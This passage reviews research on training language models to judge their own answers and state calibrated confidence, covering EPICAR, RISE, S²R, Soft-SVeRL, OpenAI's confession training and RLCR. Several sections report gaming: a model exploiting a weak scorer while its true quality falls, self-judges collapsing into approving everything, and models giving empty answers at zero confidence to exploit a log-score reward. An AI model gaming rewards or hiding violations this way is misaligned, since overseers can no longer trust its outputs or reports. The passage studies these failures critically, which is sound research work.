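EPICAR, Yeom and colleagues' method, keeps the loop but also trains on the wrong answers. In each of three rounds, the model samples several solutions to every problem in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Every solution goes into the self-evaluation data, labeled "yes" if it is right and "no" if it is wrong. The right solutions also go into the solving data. The model then trains on a shuffled mix of the two sets with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the resulting model starts the next round.

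The model's accuracy determines the balance between solving and judging, and no separate setting controls it. At 10% accuracy, 100 solutions yield 10 examples of solving, 10 of "yes" and 90 of "no". At 50% accuracy, they yield 50 of each. Yeom and colleagues see this as a natural curriculum, in which a weak model mostly learns to recognise its failures. The balance also matters for calibration, because the share of "yes" labels matches the model's accuracy. If a developer evened out the labels for a model with 10% accuracy, the loss would be lowest at an average P(yes) of 0.5.

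The labels must also be correct. The grader reads the final answer from a box, so a sound solution without a box is labeled "no". EPICAR therefore forces the model to complete the box when generating training data. When Yeom and colleagues left this step out, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 14.5% to 2.6% and its AUROC from 0.594 to 0.507, close to chance. They attribute the drop to sound solutions that the grader had marked as wrong. Qwen-3-8B lost less than two percentage points of accuracy from the same change.

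They tested the method on six open models and compared it with the untrained models and with STaR. Table cells with three values show results on MATH for the untrained model, STaR and EPICAR, in that order. The last two columns give EPICAR's Brier score and the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to EPICAR's accuracy.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | EPICAR's Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
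| Llama-3-1B | 0.525 / 0.491 / 0.573 | 0.841 / 0.838 / 0.871 | 0.800 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.555 / 0.562 / 0.568 | 0.376 / 0.382 / 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.544 / 0.570 / 0.595 | 0.496 / 0.494 / 0.415 | 0.298 | 0.123 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.408 / 0.430 / 0.637 | 0.101 / 0.124 / 0.297 | 0.323 | 0.244 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.676 / 0.765 / 0.835 | 0.093 / 0.273 / 0.137 | 0.193 | 0.246 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.727 / 0.710 / 0.797 | 0.196 / 0.179 / 0.131 | 0.206 | 0.250 |

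Discrimination was better than both the untrained model's and STaR's at every size. Accuracy matched or exceeded the untrained model's, with the largest gain for Qwen-3-8B, from 45.9% to 49.8%. Compared with the untrained models, calibration error (ECE) fell for three models and rose for the other three.

The most striking improvement in ECE was Llama-3-3B's, from 0.376 to 0.108, but its Brier score after EPICAR training is still worse than that of a constant forecast. The model solves only 8.58% of the problems, so giving 8.58% confidence every time would score about 0.078, compared with EPICAR's 0.097. The training removed most of the model's overconfidence, but its AUROC of 0.568 shows that it has little ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Only Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B beat the constant forecast after training, and Qwen-3-4B already did so narrowly before training, with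 0.232 against 0.241.

The figures for STaR don't support a strong claim about overconfidence either. Yeom and colleagues' statement that training on right answers alone substantially worsens calibration fits only one of the six models, Qwen-3-4B, where STaR raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.273. STaR changed ECE by 0.023 or less in the other five, lowering it in three, and it raised AUROC in four of the six. The case for including wrong answers rests more on the gains in discrimination than on any general harm from leaving them out.

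Qwen-3-1.7B shows most clearly how ranking and calibration can part ways. Yeom and colleagues blended the weights of the untrained and trained models in different proportions:

| Share of the trained model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.408 | 0.101 |
| 40% | 0.497 | 0.099 |
| 60% | 0.543 | 0.161 |
| 80% | 0.600 | 0.214 |
| 100% | 0.637 | 0.297 |

The untrained model tended to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, so its confidence ranked answers worse than chance. Increasing the share of the trained model steadily improved the ranking, but beyond 40% it also moved confidence further from the model's accuracy. Temperature scaling on 500 held-out problems cut the fully trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.079, so much of the error was in the overall level of confidence.

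Llama-3-1B's result is harder to explain. The model solves about 3% of the problems, so nearly all its labels should have been "no", and the loss would have been lowest with P(yes) near 3%. Its ECE of 0.871 implies an average confidence of about 90%, far from the minimum that the derivation describes. Yeom and colleagues suggest that the model produced too few right solutions to learn what distinguishes them. That could explain poor discrimination but not the high average confidence, since a model can learn to output "no" without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

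### The same confidence on easier problems

Yeom and colleagues then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems not included in the training. AUROC was again higher than for the untrained models, except for Llama-3-8B, where it stayed at 0.565. ECE fell from 0.303 to 0.020 for Llama-3-3B but rose from 0.215 to 0.364 for Qwen-3-8B.

As before, we can estimate average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy if a model is overconfident throughout, or subtracting it if the model is underconfident throughout. By this estimate, Llama-3-8B's average confidence was 56% on MATH and 60% on GSM8K, although its accuracy was 14% on MATH and 37% on GSM8K. Llama-3-3B's average confidence was about 19% on MATH and 21% on GSM8K. Its near-perfect ECE on GSM8K seems to be a coincidence, because its confidence was nearly the same on both datasets and its higher accuracy on GSM8K, 21%, happened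 to match it. Its Brier score there was 0.166, only slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.169.

Qwen-3-8B was instead underconfident on GSM8K. It solved 89% of the problems, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.11 of its ECE, and its average confidence must have been only around 53%. That is close to its 50% accuracy on MATH. Qwen-3-1.7B had an average confidence of roughly 12% on a test where it got 79% right.

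Yeom and colleagues suggest that their training teaches a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones but doesn't explicitly train its probabilities to match its accuracy. But the yes/no loss rewards that match as long as the answers resemble the training answers. A likelier explanation is that the models learned roughly how often they succeed on MATH. The training data didn't show them how that rate changes on easier problems. Qwen-3-4B is a partial exception, since its average confidence rose to around 75% on GSM8K, where it solved 88%.

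Discrimination results were less encouraging on code. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, Llama-3-8B's Brier score improved from 0.391 to 0.246, but always predicting the model's 39.3% accuracy would have scored slightly better, at 0.239. Its AUROC fell from 0.551 to 0.538. Qwen-3-8B hardly changed on either measure.

### Votes weighted by confidence

Better ranking is useful even when the probabilities are wrong. A common way to raise accuracy is to sample many solutions to a problem and take the most frequent final answer. If the model also judges each solution, each solution's vote can count in proportion to the model's confidence in it. A less frequent answer can then win if the model is confident enough in the solutions that reach it.

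Yeom and colleagues tried this on 500 MATH problems and report that EPICAR needed a third as many samples as STaR to reach about the same accuracy. Qwen-3-8B trained with EPICAR solved 58.0% of the problems with ten weighted votes. The same model trained with STaR needed 30 votes to reach 57.8% unweighted or 58.0% weighted. Llama-3-8B solved 21.8% with EPICAR and ten weighted votes, and 21.6% to 21.8% with STaR and 30 votes.

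Little of this saving comes from weighting the votes by confidence. With ten unweighted votes, the EPICAR models already solved 57.4% of problems for Qwen and 21.0% for Llama, so weighting added three and four problems out of 500, respectively. The saving also depends on which model is the baseline. The untrained Llama-3-8B solved 23.6% with 30 unweighted votes, more than STaR with 30 or EPICAR with ten. The saving is better supported for Qwen, because the untrained model also needed 30 votes to reach 58.0%.

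### Training on confidence alone

EPICAR trains a model both to solve problems and to judge its solutions. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained only the stated confidence and then examined the effect on the solutions. The model wrote ten solutions to each GSM8K problem, and the label was the percentage that were correct. The model then learned to state this number after its reasoning and answer. The loss covered only the confidence, so the model got no training signal on how to reason or what to answer.

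Unlike a "yes" or "no", this label is the same for every answer to a question, right or wrong, so it teaches the model to recognise hard questions more than to spot a bad solution. The loss also treats each number as a separate word. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart, and half are labelled 0 and half 100. The loss is then lowest when the model puts half its probability on each number, so it will write 0 or 100 but never 50. The guarantee for P(yes) therefore doesn't apply to a number that the model writes out.

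Stated confidence improved on all three tests. The table compares the models before and after training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. Neither was used in training. The last two columns give the trained model's Brier score and the score it would get by always stating a confidence equal to its accuracy.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
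|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.306 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.185 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.258 | 0.245 |

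Llama's trained confidence beats the constant forecast on both GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, and its AUROC on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.539 to 0.726. The ARC-Challenge result is good evidence that trained confidence can carry over to a different kind of question. However, Llama does worse than the constant forecast on MATH-500, and Qwen does worse than it on every test, including the one it was trained for.

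The trained Llama model also began to check its work, although it had seen no examples of checking in training. Its solutions more often contained phrases such as "recalculate" or "let me double-check". Jang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to identify self-verification in the outputs, and it found some in 20% of the trained model's solutions and in fewer than 1.5% of the original model's. Checking was most common when the model went on to state low confidence. At a stated confidence of 0, solutions were nearly five times as long as the original model's.

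The same weights produce the reasoning and the confidence, which is probably why an update aimed at one also changes the other. A further experiment supports a link between the changes in reasoning and the content of the labels. With random confidence labels instead of the real ones, Llama's solutions were about 49 tokens shorter and its accuracy was 2.1 points lower, which removed most of the 62 tokens that training had added and most of the accuracy gain. But ECE still fell from 0.21 before training to about 0.11 with random labels, about two thirds of the improvement seen with the real labels, which brought it to 0.06. A model can evidently become less overconfident just by learning to state a wider range of numbers.

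None of this proves that the model checks its work because it is unsure, or that the checks inform its confidence. Hard problems tend to produce long solutions and low success rates, so length and low confidence would go together even if neither caused the other. The model's confidence was about as well calibrated when the researchers asked for it before the reasoning as when they asked for it after, which suggests that it mostly reflects the question. A phrase like "let me double-check" also doesn't show that the model found an error. Jang and colleagues report that nearly all corrected answers contained an explicit check, but this doesn't show how many checks led to a correction. They also saw some low-confidence solutions turn into long, repetitive loops.

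They did find that low confidence could serve as a signal to try again. When Llama stated a confidence of 10 on a GSM8K problem, they prompted it to take a different approach, and accuracy on those 143 problems rose by 55 percentage points. A gain that large seems inconsistent with the stated confidence, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem should usually fail on the second attempt too. The prompt for the first attempt may partly explain the gain, because it asked for confidence before the reasoning. In other tests, this order made the trained model less accurate than the original. A fair test would also give a second attempt to randomly chosen problems and compare the gains.

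## Rewarding a model for a correct verdict on its own answer

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a "yes" or "no" that a grader has supplied. With reinforcement learning, the model solves a problem, writes its own verdict on the solution, and earns a reward if the verdict agrees with the grader's. Under RLVR the grader already marks every solution, so checking the verdicts requires no extra labels. The researchers who developed this method mostly wanted models to solve more mathematics problems, and they measured accuracy. However, the reward also encourages a model to be certain even when the evidence is mixed.

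### Solving and judging in one training step

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, call their method RISE. The model first writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. A program scores each solution 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for an unboxed answer. RISE then puts 128 of these solutions into new prompts that state the same scoring rules, and the model writes a short critique of each solution and predicts its score. A prediction that matches the program's score earns the same reward as a correct boxed answer. RISE then updates the model's weights using the solutions and critiques together.

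They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,523 of the harder problems in MATH, and trained a second set of models the same way but without the verdicts. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The last column is the verdict accuracy the RISE model would reach by calling all its solutions wrong.

| Model | Solving, without verdicts → RISE | Verdict accuracy, without verdicts → RISE | Always "wrong" |
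|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% → 24.4% | 26.8% → 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% → 33.5% | 35.8% → 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% → 42.9% | 46.6% → 69.2% | 57.1% |

Without verdict training, the models' verdicts were correct only slightly more often than their solutions, which suggests that they were approving most of what they wrote. RISE stopped this, but part of the gain in verdict accuracy comes from learning that the answer is usually wrong. The smallest model would have judged more accurately on four of the five tests by rejecting every solution. On AIME, where it solves 2.9% of the problems, its verdicts were 85.0% accurate, while rejecting every solution would have scored 97.1%.

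The largest model has the lowest verdict accuracy of the three, but it beats rejecting every answer by the widest margin. On MATH-500 its verdicts were 83.8% accurate, while approving every answer would score 74.8%, the share of problems it solves. The model can therefore tell right solutions from wrong ones, though less well than the jump from 46.6% to 69.2% suggests.

The model also has to practise judging the mistakes it currently makes. When Liu and colleagues had it judge stored solutions from a finished model instead, it solved problems about as well but judged its own work much less accurately. Judging more solutions per training step, up to one for each problem in the batch, kept raising verdict accuracy.

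### Verdicts that decide whether to try again

In RISE, the model gives its verdict in reply to a separate prompt. In *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it gives the verdict in the same response as its answer. The model attempts the problem and checks the attempt, then tries again if the verdict is "incorrect" and stops if it is "correct".

Models don't reliably produce this pattern of attempts and checks unprompted, so training starts with 3,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Each contains one to four attempts, with more for harder problems, and only the last attempt is right. The model itself wrote the wrong attempts, and GPT-4 wrote the checks. The researchers threw out any check that reached the wrong conclusion. The loss covers only the checks and the final attempt, so the model doesn't learn to write the wrong attempts.

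The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, using one of two rewards. The outcome reward gives the whole response 1 if its last answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The process reward gives each attempt and each check its own 1 or −1, and a check earns 1 when its verdict agrees with the grader's. The process version estimates whether a step did better than expected by comparing it with other steps that followed the same sequence of successes and failures.

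Fine-tuning alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. The process reward then brought it to 83.4% and the outcome reward to 84.4%. Most of the improvement came before any reward for verdicts, and much of it may have little to do with checking, since fine-tuning the same model on an equal number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a stronger reasoning model, gave 80.2%. The rewards mattered more for Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning barely changed its average over seven tests (36.6% to 36.7%), but the process reward then raised it to 38.2% and the outcome reward to 40.3%.

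The process reward raised overall verdict accuracy the most. The outcome reward did more to improve the share of errors caught and the reliability of a "correct" verdict. Those two measures decide the final answer here, because the response ends when the model misses an error. A model can have high overall verdict accuracy and still approve too many wrong answers, as Ma, Wang and colleagues found when they compared two ways of checking. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving the problem again gave the right verdict on 91% of right first answers and 57% of wrong ones. Checking the answer some other way, such as by working backwards from it, gave the right verdict on 83% and 68%. Solving again had the higher overall accuracy, but they trained on the other kind of check because it led the model to approve answers less often.

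### Training on verdicts alone

RISE and the process version of S²R reward solving and judging together, so their results don't show which reward produced which improvement. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026) separates the two rewards. One set of Qwen2.5 models received a reward only for solving problems, and another only for judging its own solutions. Both sets trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems, with the same batch size.

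Before each round of judging, the researchers discarded malformed and overlong solutions, along with problems that the model had got wrong every time. They then sampled the remaining solutions from many problems, keeping half right and half wrong, so that a model that always gave the same verdict would receive only half the available reward. Without this balancing, a weak model could get most of the reward by always answering "wrong", and a strong one by always answering "right".

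The table gives average accuracy and average response length on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
| 3B | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
| 7B | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and their responses were much shorter. But as the 1.5B model learned to solve problems, it did not get better at judging its own solutions to them.

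Verdicts on another model's solutions give a more mixed picture. The researchers had each model judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

At 7B, training the model to solve problems improved its verdicts almost as much as training it to judge its answers. The asymmetry may therefore be strongest in small models, but the paper did not test any larger than 7B.

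The other half of the finding, that training a model to judge also improves its solving, depends on how good the comparison model is. Liu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, at 73.8% on MATH-500. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, the same model scored 70.9% on that test after training to solve and 74.7% after training to judge. The two papers sample and grade answers differently, so their scores are only loosely comparable, but training to solve may not have improved this model much on this test.

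The researchers argue that the responses are shorter because a model with better judgement checks its work only when something looks wrong. To support this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to solve. Part of the difference in length could have a simpler explanation, which is that training to solve often makes responses longer, while rewarding verdicts doesn't encourage longer solutions.

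Alternating between the two rewards worked best. Compared with solving alone, it raised average accuracy from 20.2% to 22.7% at 1.5B, from 28.5% to 29.4% at 3B, and from 38.9% to 40.3% at 7B.

### Why the verdict reward favours certainty

Take a group of answers that the model cannot tell apart, of which 70% are right. Suppose the model says "yes" to each with probability s, and earns 1 when the verdict is correct and 0 when it isn't. A "yes" is correct 70% of the time and a "no" 30% of the time, so the expected reward is

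0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

This rises all the way to s = 1, where the model earns 0.7. At s = 0.7, which would be calibrated, it earns only 0.58. For any share p of right answers, the expected reward is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)s

The best s is therefore 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. Rewards of 1 and −1, as in S²R, double the slope but don't change the best s. With cross-entropy, the best s would be 0.7 when p is 0.7, because the penalty for a wrong verdict grows with the model's confidence in it. Under the verdict reward, a wrong "yes" gets the same reward whatever probability the model gave it.

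So a model can give the best possible verdicts while its probabilities are worse than useless. Suppose it can sort its answers into two equal groups, one 90% right and the other 55% right. The most accurate verdict is "yes" for both groups.

| Probability of "yes" | Average reward | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in both groups | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.55 | 0.663 | 0.169 | 0.72 |

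A model that always stated the overall accuracy, 72.5%, would get a Brier score of 0.199. The model that earns the most reward does worse than this, and its probabilities no longer reflect the difference it could detect between the two groups. The calibrated model earns less reward because it sometimes says "no" to answers that are more likely right than wrong.

Balancing the data changes how likely an answer must be to be right before "yes" is the better verdict. If 20% of a model's answers are right, balancing multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by four. Answers that had a 40% chance of being right are then right about 73% of the time in the training data, so the model learns to say "yes" to them. The best verdict on balanced data is "yes" for any answer that is more likely to be right than the model's average answer. This is useful for choosing among solutions, but a "yes" no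 longer means that the answer is probably right.

In practice, training may stop well before the model becomes certain of its verdicts. A group of identical rewards gives GRPO no learning signal, and once a model says "yes" 99% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight verdicts on one answer are unanimous. Training may also damage the ranking of answers by confidence less than it damages calibration. Let z be the log-odds of "yes", ln(s/(1 − s)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to z is (2p − 1)s(1 − s), so at the same s, z rises eight times as fast for answers with a 90% chance of being right as for answers with a 55% chance. Partway through training, the model might assign 0.999 to the former and 0.8 to the latter. Both values are too high, but their order is right, and a correction such as temperature scaling could recover some of the lost calibration.

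Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which grows with the difference between the new probabilities and the old ones. With a penalty of strength β, the best log-odds of "yes" are

starting log-odds + (expected reward for "yes" − expected reward for "no") / β

S²R sets the penalty coefficient β between 0.01 and 0.05 in reinforcement learning. For answers that are 70% right, with rewards of 1 and −1, "yes" has an expected reward 0.8 higher than "no". If the model starts undecided and β is 0.05, the optimal log-odds of "yes" are 16, which leaves "no" a probability of about one in nine million. Keeping the probability of "yes" at 0.7 would require a β of about 0.94, and that value would be wrong for answers with a different chance of being right. The other methods don't use the penalty at all. The objective in *Learning to Self-Verify* has no such term,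 and Liu and colleagues report that they disabled theirs, although they also list a coefficient for it.

Reasoning before the verdict complicates the argument further. In RISE and S²R, the model writes out a check and then gives a verdict that follows from it, so the word "correct" or "incorrect" is probably close to certain by then whatever the training did, much as answer tokens are after a long solution. The share of several independent checks that end in "correct" would be a more informative measure. One check may find an error that another misses, so this share can fall between 0 and 1 even if each verdict is certain. It may well rank answers usefully, but nothing in the reward ensures that answers judged "correct" in 70% of checks are right 70% of the time.

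None of the three papers measured calibration, so it is unknown whether these models became overconfident. The papers report verdict accuracy, and S²R also reports the share of errors caught and the reliability of approvals. Liu and colleagues claim that the verdicts provide "meaningful confidence signals for answer calibration", but their evidence is an improvement in voting. Weighting a vote among four solutions by the model's verdicts raised accuracy over an ordinary majority vote by 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.2 points for the 3B model.

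*Learning to Self-Verify* reports a similar result for its 1.5B model. On MATH-500, adding the model's verdicts to the vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% after the model was trained to judge answers, but lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% after it was trained to solve problems. As with EPICAR's weighted votes, this gain is evidence that the verdicts discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, but not that the model's confidence is calibrated.

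### When the model's verdict is also its reward

In all of these methods, an outside grader decides whether a verdict is correct, but many tasks have no such grader. In the example above, the expected reward for a verdict was 0.3 + 0.4s, where s is the rate of approval. If the model's own verdict sets the reward instead, the average reward is s, which is highest when the model approves every answer, no matter how many are right.

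In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this on requests with several requirements, such as three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel". A language model turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, a judge answers them for each response, and the reward is the share of items the response passes. They measured progress on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. The main training runs did not use the program's marks, so these marks provide an independent check on whether the responses improved.

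The method worked when the judge was a separate, more capable model. The score of Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. When the model being trained was also the judge, its score fell about 19 points, to 55.1%, by step 400. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. The judge comes to approve almost every item, so poor responses get as much reward as good ones and training no longer favors better responses.

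They give two causes: models tend to approve their own mistakes, and the same weights produce and judge the responses, so an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient without changing the responses. A further experiment suggests that the shared weights cause most of the damage. When the initial model served as a fixed judge, the trained model scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly its starting score, because it learned nothing from the weak judge but didn't get worse either.

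To remedy this, the model judges each item several times, which makes the reward less noisy. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses when the repeated verdicts mostly agree. A response is added to this set as a pass only if at least 75% of its verdicts are "yes", and as a fail only if at most 37.5% are. A penalty also lowers the rate of "yes" verdicts on responses that failed at least one item overall but still received some "yes" verdicts.

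| Version | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Known labels, three verdicts per item, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Same, with penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Known labels and recent responses, three verdicts | 76.3% |
| Known labels and recent responses, eight verdicts | 77.0% |

The full version gained 3.1 points, far less than the runs with separate judges, though those runs were longer. It is also unclear how long the remedy lasts, because the stabilised versions trained for only 100 steps, while the fall to 55.1% took up to 400. The method also now needs outside labels, because the examples with known labels tie the verdicts to the actual requirements.

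The remedy makes the judge stricter, but not necessarily better calibrated. The judge still earns 1 for matching a label and 0 otherwise, so it still has an incentive to be certain. The penalty works against that incentive, but the developer chooses its strength, and the results for the two weights suggest that too strong a penalty suppresses deserved approvals. Dash and colleagues also make a point that applies to every method in which a model judges itself. Good calibration on a fixed test set is not enough, because the model has to be calibrated on the responses it currently produces, and training keeps changing those.

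### Reporting on actions

A model can fail in ways that its final answer doesn't reveal, for example by gaming a test or ignoring a constraint. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to report such failures. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether it complied with each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

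A separate reward model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its account of compliance is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a violation doesn't lower that reward. If a single reward covered both the answer and the confession, a model that had broken a rule could get a higher reward by hiding it.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. In its confession, it reports that it did not meet the length requirement.

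Unlike the verdicts in RISE, the confessions had no correctness labels, so the reward model had to judge whether each account was convincing. OpenAI argues that this can still favour honesty, because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. To test this, the researchers used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the weak scorer in its main answers, which scored higher as their true quality fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its violations. A model that confessed every time would also reach 100%, so the rate of false confessions matters as much as this figure.

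Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model complied, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often it misbehaved. The model concealed or overlooked about 9% of its violations if it misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in one case in ten.

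OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Separating the rewards removes a reason to hide a known failure, but it can't help a model report one it hasn't noticed. An estimate of the probability that the model complied would be most useful in those cases. The confession describes uncertainties in words, and OpenAI's post gives no figures on how often the model had failed where it expressed doubt.

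## Rewarding stated confidence with a scoring rule

A reward for correct verdicts pushes a model towards certainty, because a wrong "yes" gets the same penalty however sure the model was. If the model writes its confidence as a number instead, the reward can depend on how far off the number was. Damani and colleagues used this idea in a training method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Several groups have since used RLCR as their baseline, and their results show its strengths and limits.

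### The reward

Under RLCR, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A checker then sets z to 1 if the answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. The reward for the whole response is

reward = z − (q − z)²

The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score of that one answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

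p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, so the best report is q = p, and an honest model earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
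|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

Claiming certainty costs this model 0.09 compared with honesty. Under the verdict reward, certainty would have paid best.

The table also shows that, at a given confidence q, a right answer scores 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 2 at 100% confidence, 0.2 at 10%, and 0 at 0%. This is a drawback on questions where the model has little confidence, because RLCR gives it little reason to find the right answer, whereas the ordinary reward for a right answer is always 1.

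### Why some scoring rules fail

The Brier score is only one of many proper scoring rules, and the best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. It also makes honesty the best policy for any given answer, but it can make a bad answer more profitable than a good one. With the log score in place of the Brier term, an honest model earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

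For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence gets exactly 0, which is better than the expected reward for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

When stated confidence is low, a scoring rule can penalize a right answer more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the reward for being right must be at least as large as the largest such gap. The largest gap is 1 for the Brier score, but the log score has no limit, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough for it.

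RLCR uses the smallest weight that satisfies this condition. If a right answer earns λ instead of 1, an honest model with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p² + (λ − 1)p. With λ at 0.5, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.06 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. With λ at 2, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds at least 0.01 to the average reward, even on the hardest questions. The proof allows any weight of 1 or more, so a developer could strengthen the incentive to answer well without losing the incentive to be honest.

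Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a small artificial task. The model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under the Brier version, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. Under the log version, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero but its ECE and Brier score were perfect.

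The same thing happened on HotpotQA, a real task, when a model already trained to answer its questions was rewarded only for calibration. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. The log version of RLCR did not collapse on HotpotQA, though it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%). So a flaw in the reward can go unnoticed if training never finds the behaviour that exploits it.

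### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B in their main experiments. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, which gave the model clear reasons to be unsure. They trained another model on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They used GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, a step that Bereket and Leskovec had found harmful to calibration.

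| Trained on → tested on | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA → six other tests | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths → maths | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
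| Maths → five other tests | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination in every row. On HotpotQA its Brier score was 0.21, which is better than the 0.24 the model would get by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The results on new tasks are good only by comparison with RLVR. A model that stated 50% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the maths-trained model's score outside maths.

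Damani and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge the RLVR model's answers, using cross-entropy on correctness labels. This judge nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.22, and it separated correct from incorrect maths answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR's advantage was mostly on new tasks, where its ECE was 0.25 and the maths-trained judge's was 0.33. RLCR also needs only one model at inference.

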